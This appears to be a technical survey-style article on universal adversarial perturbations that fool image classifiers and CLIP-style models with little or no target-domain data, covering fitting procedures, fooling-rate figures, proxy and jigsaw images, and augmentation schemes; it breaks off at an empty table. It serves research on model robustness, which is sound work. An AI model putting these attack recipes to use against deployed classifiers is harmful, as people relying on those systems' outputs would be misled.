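# Universal adversarial perturbations built without access to target-domain data

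## What a universal perturbation is and what it means to lack target data

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single fixed change, bounded in size, that alters a model's output on most inputs it is added to. In image recognition, where most of the research has taken place, it is a faint pattern with the same dimensions as the picture. Adding the same pattern to a photograph of a dog, a teapot or a bridge will probably change the classifier's label, though a person can hardly see the difference. Researchers first made such patterns by fitting them to thousands of images of the kind they wanted the model to get wrong. Later methods need far fewer of those images, and some need none.

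Universal perturbations extend an older idea, the adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines this as an input designed to make a model err even though it resembles a valid input to a human. The best-known case comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, correctly labels a picture of a panda, but when a faint pattern is added, it labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence. To make the pattern, an attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss (a measure of its error) with respect to each pixel, which shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would increase the error. The attacker then changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the error. The pattern is made for that one picture, so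 attacking another picture this way requires a new gradient, and therefore access to a model. A universal perturbation is computed once, beforehand, and the attacker then only has to add it to each new picture.

### Definition and budget

Write f(x) for the label that a classifier gives to image x. A perturbation δ is universal for a target domain, meaning the kind of inputs on which its maker wants it to work, if

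f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) for most x in the domain, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

"Most" has no agreed threshold. Under the second condition, no pixel value may change by more than ε, the budget. The usual budget is 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, or about 4% of the range. That is large by the standards of single-image attacks. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) note that on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a budget of 2 is often enough to degrade an ordinary classifier considerably when the perturbation is fitted to each picture.

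A UAP is one kind of trigger, which is any fixed addition to an input that produces a chosen or wrong output. The original universal perturbations were faint patterns covering the whole image. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) also describes universal attacks on speech, video and text classifiers. In the text attacks, the perturbation is a short sequence of tokens that an attacker adds to any sentence.

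### Origin

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016, published 2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed that such patterns exist for the leading classifiers of the day. Their procedure goes through the fitting images one at a time and skips any whose label the current δ already changes. For each remaining image, a subroutine called DeepFool finds roughly the smallest extra change that would push it over the decision boundary, the surface in image space where the label flips. The procedure adds that change to δ, shrinks the sum to fit the budget, and repeats until δ flips the labels of enough of the fitting images.

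They fitted δ to 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class, and tested it on the 50,000 unseen images of the ImageNet validation set. With a budget of 10, the perturbations changed the networks' labels on 77.8% (VGG-19) to 93.7% (VGG-F) of the validation images. The perturbations hardly overfitted. For VGG-16, labels changed on 78.5% of the fitting images and 78.3% of the validation images.

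When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reduced the number of images to 500, fewer than one per class, the perturbation for GoogLeNet still changed more than 30% of the validation labels, compared with 78.9% with the full 10,000. They took this as a sign of remarkable generalisation. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, stressed instead that the procedure needs a minimum amount of data and weakens as the data run out. Both readings fit the results, and the second prompted the search for methods that need no such data.

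### The standard optimisation

The original procedure is slow, because it solves a small optimisation problem for every image that δ does not yet fool. Shafahi and colleagues replaced it with a single objective, the average loss over n images:

maximise (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here f stands for the network's full output rather than its top label, L is the loss, and yᵢ is the label of image xᵢ. The method is stochastic gradient ascent. Take a small batch of images, add the current δ to each, and average the gradients of the loss with respect to δ. Then update

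δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g)),

where g is the averaged gradient, α the step size, and "clip" cuts every entry back to the range from −ε to ε. The network's own weights stay frozen throughout. Later papers call this procedure SPGD, for stochastic projected gradient descent, although it climbs the loss rather than descending it.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*, give typical settings of 10,000 images, batches of 250, twenty passes, and a step of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, which makes 800 updates. The change to any pixel can reach its limit of 10 in ten steps, and further steps cannot take it past 10. Liu and colleagues also set yᵢ to the label the model gives the clean image, so the fitting needs no human labels.

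Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, has no upper limit, so a perturbation could in principle maximise the average loss by making the network extremely wrong on a single image. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss, and their attack on the network Inception-V3 worked better with a cap of 9 than with no cap. They also compared their method with the older procedure, running each for ten passes over the same 5,000 images. On Inception-V1, their method took 482 seconds and cut validation accuracy from 69.7% to 19.8%, while the older procedure took 9,856 seconds and cut it only to 40.7%.

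SPGD, the baseline researchers try to beat with later methods, also depends on data, though how much varies widely between networks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, ran it with 10,000 images and again with 500, each time testing on the same network they used to fit the perturbation. With fewer images, the share of changed labels fell from 96.30% to 89.20% on AlexNet, from 92.81% to 73.10% on VGG16, and from 90.33% to 18.87% on ResNet152, a much deeper network.

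Some of that collapse may come from too few updates rather than too few images. At a fixed number of passes, 500 images give the optimiser one-twentieth as many updates as 10,000 do, and the settings in the paper suggest that this is what happened. Another of its experiments also suggests this. When the perturbation was fitted to AlexNet and VGG16 together, adding momentum (which carries each step's direction over into the next) raised the average result across six networks from 37.22% to 54.34% with 500 images, but only from 67.31% to 69.11% with 10,000. Shafahi and colleagues, who gave their small sets more passes, still found that the attack improved significantly once there were more images than classes. Having few images therefore does weaken the attack, but a comparison at equal passes probably exaggerates the effect.

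### Fooling rate

The percentages above are fooling rates, which measure the share of test images whose predicted label the perturbation changes. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) reports a fooling rate of 96.26%, or 48,130 of 50,000 images, for a perturbation fitted to VGG16 without any images and then tested on the ImageNet validation set.

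This figure counts changed predictions regardless of the true labels, so it does not mean that accuracy fell by 96 points. Suppose a classifier already mistakes a photograph of a wolf for a husky. The image counts as fooled if the perturbation changes the prediction to "coyote", which leaves accuracy the same, or to "wolf", which raises it.

The gap between the share of labels changed and the accuracy lost can be large. Shafahi and colleagues measured a VGG16 that classified 70.9% of the validation images (35,450) correctly. If a perturbation changed 48,130 labels on a network with that accuracy, at least 12,680 of them would belong to images the network had already misclassified. No perturbation could lower that network's accuracy by more than 70.9 points.

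For this reason Shafahi and colleagues report accuracy instead. Mopuri and colleagues defend the fooling rate because they want to measure how far a perturbation moves a model's output, so a stable classifier should score low even if it is inaccurate. Accuracy seems the better guide to harm to someone who relies on the model, but the fooling rate remains the field's standard measure, so comparisons between methods mostly have to use it.

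Even random noise gives a fooling ratio above zero. Mopuri and colleagues added random noise within the same budget of 10 and found that it changed between 8.40% (VGG-19) and 12.9% (CaffeNet) of labels. The 18.87% on ResNet152 therefore looks even weaker, because random noise changed 8.99% of labels on a network of the same design. A stricter measure, the targeted fooling ratio, counts only images that the network assigns to one class chosen in advance.

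### Levels of data access

"Without target data" covers several situations, ranging from having the labelled training set to having no real images at all. In between are small samples, and even very small ones can still be useful. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2017) reports a fooling rate of 56% with as few as 16 images. The examples in the table come from different methods, so the column does not show how a single method performs as it gets less data.

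| Data at hand | Example |
|---|---|
| Labelled training set | Shafahi and colleagues: 5,000 training images; VGG16 accuracy falls from 70.9% to 22.5% |
| Unlabelled sample from the target domain | Liu and colleagues: 10,000 images with the model's own predictions as labels; 98.36% fooling on VGG16 |
| A few hundred images | Zhang and colleagues (2025): SPGD with 500 images; 73.10% on VGG16 |
| One to some dozens | Khrulkov and Oseledets: 16 images; 56% |
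| Images from another domain | Zhang and colleagues' survey: photographs from the COCO collection in place of ImageNet; 92.2% on VGG16 |
| None | Lee and colleagues: noise and the perturbation itself; 96.26% on VGG16 |

Papers use "data-free" loosely. The survey counts the COCO result as data-free because the attacker never uses the original training data. Strictly, only the last row qualifies, and even there "data-free" usually describes only the fitting. Mopuri and colleagues used 1,000 unrelated photographs to decide when to stop, and Lee and colleagues chose their settings on ImageNet's training set.

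An attacker's access to the model is separate from their access to data. The target model is the one under attack, and the surrogate model is the one whose gradients or weights the attacker uses to make the perturbation. In a white-box attack, they are the same network. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the target's parameters, so they make the perturbation on a surrogate and hope it transfers. Lee and colleagues fitted a perturbation to VGG16 without using any images. It fooled VGG16 on 96.26% of the validation set, but AlexNet on only 50.40%.

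Most data-free methods need extensive access to a model. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues takes a surrogate model as input, and that of Mopuri and colleagues increases the internal activations of a trained network, which requires the weights. In contrast, the survey describes an attack called DUAttack that uses only the final label the target model returns.

Earlier tests sometimes failed to separate access to the model from access to its training data. Mopuri and colleagues criticize the original work on universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) for assuming knowledge of the target's training data, and they call attacks under that assumption "semi white-box". An attacker who cannot see the model's weights often lacks the training set too.

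### Why the data may be missing, and who cares

Trained models are often shared without their training data. A hospital can share a diagnostic network but not the scans, which are confidential patient data, and a company can publish a model's weights but withhold the training images because they are proprietary or are users' private photographs. Lee and colleagues say that access to target-domain data is often impractical, and the survey describes access to the original training set as an unreasonable assumption.

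Lacking target data makes an attack harder, so a method that works without it puts more models at risk. An auditor who receives a network without its data faces much the same problem. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (2020) covers one such audit, the search for a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and later activates with a trigger. One of its two detectors needs only a few samples and checks for signs of the backdoor in perturbations fitted to each image separately and to all the images together. The other examines how the network's neurons respond and can run on random noise.

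Some papers use universal perturbations to protect models or images. *LymphNode* (2026) proposes one as a lock on a proprietary network. The owner knows exactly which model the perturbation has to disable, so it doesn't need to transfer to other networks. The priority is setup that takes few resources, so the paper adopts the data-free method of Mopuri and colleagues. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) adds a perturbation to photographs to disrupt malicious edits by overriding the content that an AI image editor picks up. Its data-free version fits the perturbation using noise or jigsaw patterns and a single target image, which supplies the content that the editor should pick up instead.

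## Why a perturbation can outweigh images it was never fitted to

When an attacker adds a universal perturbation to a photograph, the photograph mostly stops determining the network's output, even though its pixel values are far larger than the perturbation's. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) compared a network's outputs for an image alone, for the perturbation alone, and for the two added together. The combined output followed the output for the perturbation and hardly resembled the output for the image. If the image contributes so little, its subject should hardly matter either, and a perturbation fitted to one collection of photographs should work on another.

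### Correlating the logits

An ImageNet classifier computes 1,000 scores, one per class, before turning them into probabilities. These scores are the logits, and the highest one fixes the label. Zhang and colleagues use all 1,000 as a description of how the network responds to an input. They run three inputs through it separately, the image a, the perturbation b and the sum c = a + b, which gives three lists of logits, L_a, L_b and L_c. Then they compute the Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) of L_c with each of the other two lists:

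PCC(X, Y) = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y),

where cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. The coefficient is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together in a perfect straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Whichever input correlates more strongly with the sum counts as dominant.

To check the measure, they added 1,000 random pairs of ordinary photographs and ran the sums through the network VGG19. In 445 pairs, the sum got the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation 96% of the time. In the other 555 pairs, the sum got a third label, and the two correlations were closer together. So the measure is reliable when one input clearly dominates the prediction, which happened in fewer than half of the pairs.

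The table shows the results for a photograph of a lorikeet on VGG19, as reported in the paper's supplementary material. The targeted perturbations are meant to make the network predict the class "sea lion".

| Added to the lorikeet | Correlation of the sum with the image | Correlation of the sum with the addition | Label of the sum (confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.21 | lorikeet (99.98%) |
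| Untargeted UAP | 0.14 | 0.84 | Yorkshire terrier (6.19%) |
| Targeted UAP | 0.06 | 0.95 | sea lion (100%) |
| Untargeted perturbation made for this photograph | 0.95 | −0.01 | macaw (50.09%) |
| Targeted perturbation made for this photograph | 0.62 | 0.25 | sea lion (8.39%) |

Adding random noise to the lorikeet photograph barely changes the network's output. When either universal perturbation is added instead, it dominates the output, and the photograph has about as little influence as the noise had. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features in their own right and that "images behave like noise to them". The effect is weaker for untargeted perturbations and varies between networks. For a photograph of a water tower on AlexNet, the output for the combined image correlated at 0.62 with the output for an untargeted perturbation alone and at 0.25 with the output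 for the photograph alone.

The last two rows show that a high correlation with the clean image's logits does not guarantee an unchanged label, although a low correlation goes along with a changed one. The perturbation made for this one photograph changes the label from lorikeet to macaw, yet the logits of the perturbed photograph still correlate at 0.95 with those of the clean one. A correlation over 1,000 logits can stay high while the top two change places.

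Some photographs outweigh the perturbation. A photograph of a pineapple kept its label under both universal perturbations, and its logits correlated with those of the sum at 0.96 and 0.85. It also dominated a photograph of a jeep when Zhang and colleagues added the two, so its resistance seems to come from the image itself and not from a weakness in one particular perturbation.

### The dominant label

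If the perturbation largely determines the logits, it should push most images towards the same label. In their original paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its images received after the attack. Many arrows led to a few "dominant labels", although the procedure had no target class. They guessed that these labels occupy large regions of image space, so a push in almost any direction would probably move an image into one.

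Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) tested that guess in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack*. They fitted an untargeted perturbation to VGG16 that changed 97.4% of the labels on the ImageNet validation set, and the network labelled 90.1% of all the images "brain coral". If this happened because brain coral has a large region, random noise should often produce the same label. But under noise strong enough to change 42.7% of the labels, the network labelled only 50 of the 50,000 images brain coral. This argument assumes that a label's share of the fooled images reflects the size of its region, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the original authors never said this.

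Their second test does not depend on that assumption. They fitted perturbations to photographs from a single class and found that the dominant label depended on the class. According to the supplement to the 2021 paper, the dominant label was "candle" for quilts, "peacock" for accordions and "dome" for tow trucks, and repeated runs on the same class mostly gave the same result. Fixed regions alone would not produce this, although the original hypothesis allowed for several dominant labels. The perturbations also remained strong. On VGG16, the one fitted to quilts changed 91.8% of labels, compared with 97.4% for one fitted to all classes, though the gap was wider on ResNet152 (77.6% and 90.2%).

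Logit dominance is a simpler explanation. When Zhang and colleagues fed the VGG16 perturbation alone to the network, the classes with the highest logits were almost exactly those with the highest average logits across all the perturbed images. On this explanation, the dominant label is the one the network gives the perturbation itself, and the images used to fit the perturbation influence which label that is.

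Dominance explains the newer methods, which fit the perturbation by gradient, better than it explains the original one. In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) measured the share of perturbed images that VGG19 assigned to the single most common class. The share was 87.30% with the 2020 method of Zhang and colleagues but only 15.67% with the original procedure, even though that procedure changes 77.8% of the labels on this network. A perturbation can evidently fool most images without imposing one label on them.

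### Replacing the target images

If images act as background noise, the fitting needs backgrounds of some kind but not photographs from the target domain. Zhang and colleagues tested this in their 2020 paper with a targeted attack that later papers call DF-UAP. Write l_i(x + δ) for the logit of class i and t for the target class. The method minimises

max( maxᵢ≠ₜ lᵢ(x + δ) − lₜ(x + δ), −κ ), with κ = 10.

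The inner difference is the lead of the strongest rival class over the target class. Once the target class leads by 10 on an image, the loss for that image stops falling and the image no longer affects the update, so the fitting depends only on images that haven't reached that margin. In the version that worked best overall, the gradient passes only through the target logit, so the updates are computed to raise the sea lion score, not to lower the others. The optimiser runs for 1,000 updates on batches of 32 images, and after each update it rescales δ so that the largest pixel change equals the budget of 10.

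The optimisation images came from ImageNet itself or from one of three proxy collections: COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday objects, and Places365, which contains scenes. All perturbations were tested on ImageNet. Each cell in the table gives the fooling rate, followed by the share of images pushed into the target class, both averaged over eight target classes.

| Network | Fitted to ImageNet | Fitted to COCO | Fitted to Places365 |
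|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.9% / 48.6% | 89.9% / 47.2% | 90.0% / 42.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 77.7% / 59.9% | 76.8% / 59.8% | 76.4% / 60.0% |
| VGG16 | 92.5% / 75.0% | 92.2% / 75.1% | 92.1% / 73.4% |
| VGG19 | 91.6% / 71.6% | 91.6% / 68.8% | 91.5% / 64.5% |
| ResNet152 | 80.8% / 66.3% | 79.9% / 65.7% | 78.0% / 62.5% |

Changing the source of the images lowers the fooling rate by at most 2.8 points. The same change lowered the original procedure's fooling rate on GoogLeNet from 78.9% to 28.2%, so part of the early dependence on target data came from that procedure.

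Some perturbations often miss the target class, which the averages don't show. On VGG19, perturbations aimed at "fig" caused 74.4% of images to be classified as fig when fitted to ImageNet, 51.6% when fitted to COCO and only 24.3% when fitted to Places365, although the fooling rate stayed above 93% in all three cases. The perturbations fitted to COCO and Places365 still outweighed the images, but often produced the wrong label.

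The idea that images act only as noise fits the results less well when there are few of them. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of optimisation images for VGG16. Ten ImageNet photographs gave a fooling rate of 87.08%, and ten from Places365 gave 41.86%. With 100 images the rates were 92.28% and 78.17%, and they did not come within a percentage point of each other until 1,000. If the images served only as noise, ten of either kind should have done about equally well. Photographs from the target domain evidently contain something useful that a proxy collection supplies only in large numbers. This matters to an attacker who has a handful of reference images and could borrow thousands of others.

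Perturbations fitted over backgrounds with no natural content failed at the targeted task. On VGG19, a perturbation fitted over plain white images changed 37.0% of labels but sent only 0.1% of images to the target class, "sea lion". The network classified this perturbation as a sea lion when shown it alone, but the fitting had included no natural image features, and the perturbation did not outweigh them when added to real images. A perturbation fitted over Gaussian noise did no better, and the network classified that pattern as a zebra, perhaps because it contained stripes.

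For untargeted attacks, the 2020 method also needs every optimisation image to have a label from the network's own list, because its loss lowers the logit of each image's correct class. A COCO photograph of a crowded street may have no correct ImageNet label. The paper therefore used ImageNet's training set for these attacks.

### Cosine-UAP

The 2021 paper removes the labels. Its method, Cosine-UAP, compares the logits of an image before and after the perturbation and minimises their cosine similarity:

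cos(l(x), l(x + δ)) = l(x) · l(x + δ) / (‖l(x)‖ ‖l(x + δ)‖).

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides by their lengths as vectors, so only the direction of the logits matters. The Pearson coefficient is the same calculation after subtracting each list's average. The formula doesn't include a class, and x can be any image.

Take a network with three classes, dog, teapot and bridge, and a photograph with logits (5, 1, 0), which the network labels "dog".

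| Input | Logits (dog, teapot, bridge) | Cosine similarity to the clean image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (5, 1, 0) | 1 | dog |
| Image plus δ, early in the fitting | (4, 2, 0) | 22 / (√26 · √20) ≈ 0.96 | dog |
| Image plus δ, late in the fitting | (0, 1, 5) | 1 / (√26 · √26) ≈ 0.04 | bridge |

Suppose the final δ, fed to the network alone, gives (−1, 1, 6). This output's cosine similarity to the last row is 31 / (√38 · √26) ≈ 0.99. The perturbation now dominates the output, although the loss had no term for "bridge" or for similarity between δ and the sum.

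Low similarity does not guarantee a new label. Logits of (1, 0, −9) would have a similarity of only about 0.11 to those of the clean image, but the label would still be "dog". In practice the objective works well. Zhang and colleagues ran it for 1,000 updates, which took about a minute on one graphics processor. Perturbations fitted to ImageNet images reached fooling rates of 97.4% on VGG16 and 90.2% on ResNet152, compared with 94.30% and 90.08% for the untargeted form of their labelled 2020 method.

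If the perturbation works by dominating the image, it could instead be fitted to do so directly, by maximising the similarity between the logits of δ and those of x + δ. Zhang and colleagues tried this and got lower fooling rates on most networks, including 80.2% on ResNet152. Ye and colleagues built their method on the same objective and reached 94.17% on ResNet152. Their settings give about 12,500 updates on ImageNet images, so the results may differ because of how long the perturbations were fitted.

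Ye and colleagues also extend the proxy-image test to untargeted attacks without labels. On six of seven networks, the success rates of their perturbations fitted to COCO came within one percentage point of those fitted to ImageNet. On DenseNet121, the rate was 91.14% with COCO, compared with 95.61% with ImageNet.

### Noise and jigsaw images

Cosine-UAP accepts any image, so Zhang and colleagues could also replace the photographs with artificial images. They argued that, like natural images, a good substitute should have mostly similar values in neighbouring pixels and a mix of coarse and fine detail. They used jigsaw images, which are random arrangements of coloured blocks whose size varies from one image to the next. The program generates new ones during fitting, so the method needs no stored images.

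The table gives fooling rates for Cosine-UAP with different optimisation images, and its last column averages over AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG16, VGG19 and ResNet152.

| Optimisation images | GoogLeNet | VGG16 | ResNet152 | Average of five networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 90.5% | 97.4% | 90.2% | 94.2% |
| Jigsaw, varying block size | 87.6% | 89.5% | 65.4% | 84.1% |
| Jigsaw, fixed block size | 78.6% | 85.6% | 62.9% | 79.4% |
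| Gaussian noise | 48.7% | 76.1% | 49.9% | 67.9% |
| Flat single-colour images | 39.9% | 81.3% | 29.9% | 62.1% |
| Uniform noise | 40.3% | 72.3% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

When both were fitted to Gaussian noise, the untargeted Cosine-UAP changed 75.4% of labels on VGG19, compared with 33.5% for the perturbation targeted at the sea lion class. An untargeted perturbation can push images toward whichever class is easiest to reach, so the background probably matters less.

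Zhang and colleagues point out that jigsaw images slightly outperform the original procedure with real training data, which averaged 82.5% on the same networks. That comparison makes jigsaw images look better than they are, because the original procedure uses data poorly. With the same loss, replacing photographs with jigsaw images lowers performance by ten points on average, and by nearly 25 on ResNet152. Jigsaw images have both of the two properties of natural images, while flat images and noise each have only one and do worse. The artificial background seems to matter because it trains the perturbation to work despite the kind of structure found in photographs.

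### Patterns made without optimisation

Some patterns need no fitting, and so no images or surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues tested eight networks on ImageNet photographs after adding a checkerboard that brightened and darkened alternate two-by-two-pixel squares by the full budget. Their budget was 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or 25.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so their results are not comparable with fooling rates at a budget of 10.

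Average accuracy was 25.3% under the checkerboard, 32.3% under repeated vertical lines, 35.9% under horizontal lines, and 67.3% under random noise of the same strength. The best earlier method for an attacker without access to the target model or its training set had reduced accuracy to 31.2%. That method trains a substitute network on a few images and then computes a separate perturbation for each picture. Accuracy under the checkerboard varied widely between networks and was 2.3% on MobileNet v2 but 50.5% on SENet.

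The checkerboard also fits the explanation that the perturbation dominates the image. Most networks classify the checkerboard on its own as "window screen", a class whose photographs often show such a grid. Zhang and colleagues found that its influence on VGG16 was strongest in the middle layers, whereas random noise affected only the first few.

### What causes the dominance

Correlating logits describes a network's output, but doesn't identify which properties of the perturbation the network responds to or which layers amplify them. One candidate property is high-frequency content, meaning fine detail and sharp edges rather than broad areas of colour. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) combined the coarse content of one photograph with the fine content of another. To a person, the hybrid looks like the photograph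 that supplied the coarse content. VGG19 gave the correct label for the fine content in 15.95% of cases and for the coarse content in 0.87%. When the two were shown separately, its accuracy was much closer, at 23.13% for fine content and 16.07% for coarse content.

Filtering the perturbation also suggests that its fine detail matters most. Forcing it to be smooth sharply lowered the attack's success, while removing its coarse content cut the fooling rate on VGG19 only from 94.4% to 90.1%. Images with a lot of fine detail also resist the attack better. Zhang and colleagues' paper on Cosine-UAP examines which images kept their labels on VGG16 under separately fitted perturbations. One perturbation failed on 1,282 of the 50,000 validation images and another on 1,307, with 1,028 images in common, where chance would give about 34. The resistant images tended to contain edges and repetitive patterns.

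Frequency cannot be the whole cause, because random noise also contains fine detail and changes few labels at the same budget. The detail must be organised in a way that later layers respond to. An experiment by Ye and colleagues suggests that much of the effect arises before the final classification. They took a VGG19 trained on ImageNet, froze its convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and retrained only the classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. With the perturbation made for the original network, the retrained network classified 99.99% of the CIFAR-10 pictures as "frog". An explanation based on a layer's singular vectors, the directions it amplifies most, comes closer to a cause because it starts from the weights.

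Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, examined what sort of features these are, using targeted perturbations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In keeping with the feature account, the small patches of a perturbation that fooled the network best were also those in which a person could most easily recognise the target class, for example from the outline of a bird. A universal perturbation also kept some of its effect when they shifted it sideways or vertically, while perturbations made for single images dropped to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

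In their other main experiment, they gave each training image a random target class, added a perturbation aimed at that class, and relabelled the image as that class, so that only the perturbations connected images with labels. A new network trained on these images and tested on normal photographs reached 74.5% accuracy when the perturbations had been made for each image separately, but only 23.2% when they were universal (chance is about 10%). Although the universal perturbations look more like their target classes to people, they carry less of the information that helps a new network recognise those classes.

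This may be why a perturbation that dominates images on one network often fails to do so on another. Park and colleagues found that universal perturbations transferred less well than perturbations made for single images, even to a second network of the same design. Zhang and colleagues (2020) used COCO images to fit a perturbation to VGG16 with "sea lion" as the target label. It changed 93.62% of labels on VGG16 and made the network classify 82.90% of images as "sea lion". The figures were 82.99% and 13.69% on the closely related VGG19, and 36.73% and 0.01% on ResNet152. Changing the network reduced both effects, especially control over the label, while changing the fitting images made very little difference to this method.

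## Getting more out of a few images by cropping, mixing and tiling

Having only a few target-domain images lowers an attacker's fooling rate far more on some networks than on others. The table below gives the SPGD fooling rates that Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured on five networks, in order of depth.

### What few images cost

| Network | Layers with weights | 10,000 images | 500 images | Points lost |
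|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 | 96.30% | 89.20% | 7.1 |
| VGG16 | 16 | 92.81% | 73.10% | 19.7 |
| VGG19 | 19 | 92.90% | 65.49% | 27.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 22 | 86.09% | 55.35% | 30.7 |
| ResNet152 | 152 | 90.33% | 18.87% | 71.5 |

The loss rises with depth, plausibly because a pixel's effect on a deep network's output passes through many steps that depend on the rest of the image. Gradients from different images would then be less similar, and finding a direction that works for most images would take more of them. Depth can't be the whole explanation, though. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 images and reached 94.08% on MobileNet-v2 but only 80.30% on ResNet50, which is about equally deep.

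This loss is usually called overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploits details of the fitting images that other images lack. But the smaller set probably also meant fewer updates, 80 instead of 1,600. Either problem would lower the fooling rate on new images, but only an overfitted perturbation would still fool the images it was fitted to. The published fooling rates cover only new images, so they can't separate the two explanations.

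Other results from the same experiments suggest that the ResNet152 perturbation fitted to 500 images was largely unfinished. It changed 30.23% of labels on AlexNet and 27.33% on VGG16, more than on ResNet152 itself, whereas the one fitted to 10,000 images was strongest on ResNet152 by a wide margin. Five hundred images were also enough for a much stronger attack, since DM-UAP, which slightly alters both the images and the network during fitting, reached 83.92% with that number.

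With still fewer images, the perturbation becomes a different kind of pattern. Park and colleagues fitted targeted perturbations to sets of 1 to 256 images, then repeated their test of how much a new network can learn from the perturbations alone. The new network's accuracy was 74.5% when each perturbation came from one image, 57.4% with eight images, 34.3% with sixteen and 21.8% with 32, and it fell only slightly further, to 19.1%, with 256. Perturbations therefore seem to lose most of their single-image character between about eight and 32 images, at least on this ten-class problem. Shapes that a person could recognise as the target class became obvious only from about 64 images.

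### What a crop or a flip does to the gradient

Augmentation, a standard technique for training classifiers, makes several altered copies of each image. To fit a universal perturbation this way, the attacker draws a random transformation T, such as a crop enlarged to full size, and applies it to image x. The model labels the result. The attacker then adds δ, which stays where it was, and computes the gradient of the loss at every pixel of δ. With n images and m views of each, the averaged gradient is

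g = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σₖ ∇_δ L(f(Tₖ(xᵢ) + δ), yᵢₖ),

where yᵢₖ is the model's label for that view before the perturbation is added. The label needs recomputing because a crop of a dog on a sofa may show only the sofa.

One pixel of δ might lie over the edge of the dog's ear in the original photograph. A flip moves the ear, so the same pixel now lies over the wall. A crop changes the ear's position and size and removes part of the scene, and a rotation changes the angle of every edge. If the gradient at this pixel is −2 for the original, +3 for the flipped copy, +2 for a crop and +1 for a rotated copy, the average is +1. SPGD uses only the sign, so it would darken the pixel if it had only the original and brighten it if it had all four views. Averaging partly cancels the influence of the ear's exact position and leaves the direction that works across the four views as a whole.

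All four views still show the same dog, however. A simple model makes the limit clear. Treat each gradient as the sum of a part shared by all images, an error caused by the photograph's content, and an error caused by the particular view. If the errors are independent, with variances σ_c² for content and σ_v² for view, the variance of the averaged error is

σ_c²/n + σ_v²/(nm).

Cropping raises m, which appears only in the second term. If both variances are 1, ten photographs with one view each give 0.2. Ten views of each photograph lower this to 0.11, and more views cannot bring it below 0.1. Twenty photographs with one view each would reach 0.1. Real gradients do not follow this formula exactly, and the benefit of cropping depends on the photograph. A crop of a bus and a crop of a shop window from the same crowded street scene can be almost as useful as two photographs, while crops from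 a close-up of a teapot add much less.

Transforming the perturbation instead of the images can help it withstand distortion before it reaches the model, but doesn't add variety to the images. In *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Xu and Singh (2022) made perturbations that keep working after rotation or contrast changes, and report up to 23% more robustness than earlier methods.

### ScMix: mixing views and mixing photographs

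ScMix combines new views of an image with content borrowed from other images. It is part of ETU, an attack that Zhang, Huang and Bai (2024) introduced in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models*. The target models, such as CLIP, turn a picture and a caption into lists of numbers called embeddings, which should be similar if the two belong together. ETU fits one perturbation that moves the embeddings of pictures away from those of their captions.

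The first step, self-mixing, takes two random crops of image xᵢ, enlarges both to full size and blends them:

x̂ᵢ = η xᵢ¹ + (1 − η) xᵢ², with η = max(η′, 1 − η′) and η′ drawn from Beta(4, 4).

The Beta distribution yields values between 0 and 1, here mostly near the middle, and taking the maximum ensures that the first crop has at least half the weight. The second step, cross-mixing, adds a faint copy of another image xⱼ from the same batch:

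x̃ᵢ = 0.8 x̂ᵢ + 0.2 xⱼ.

With η = 0.6, each pixel of the result is 48% first crop, 32% second crop and 20% other photograph. Both crops come from the original image, so it stays dominant and its caption still fits. Self-mixing adds only new views of that image, while cross-mixing adds new combinations of content from photographs the attacker already has, so it requires at least two.

Zhang, Huang and Bai compared ScMix with other augmentations. They fitted perturbations to one version of CLIP using the Flickr30K collection and tested them on other versions using MSCOCO. The table shows how often the perturbation stopped the model from ranking a correct caption first. The first row is for a variant of ETU that uses no augmented images.

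| Augmentation | CLIP with ResNet50 | CLIP with ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
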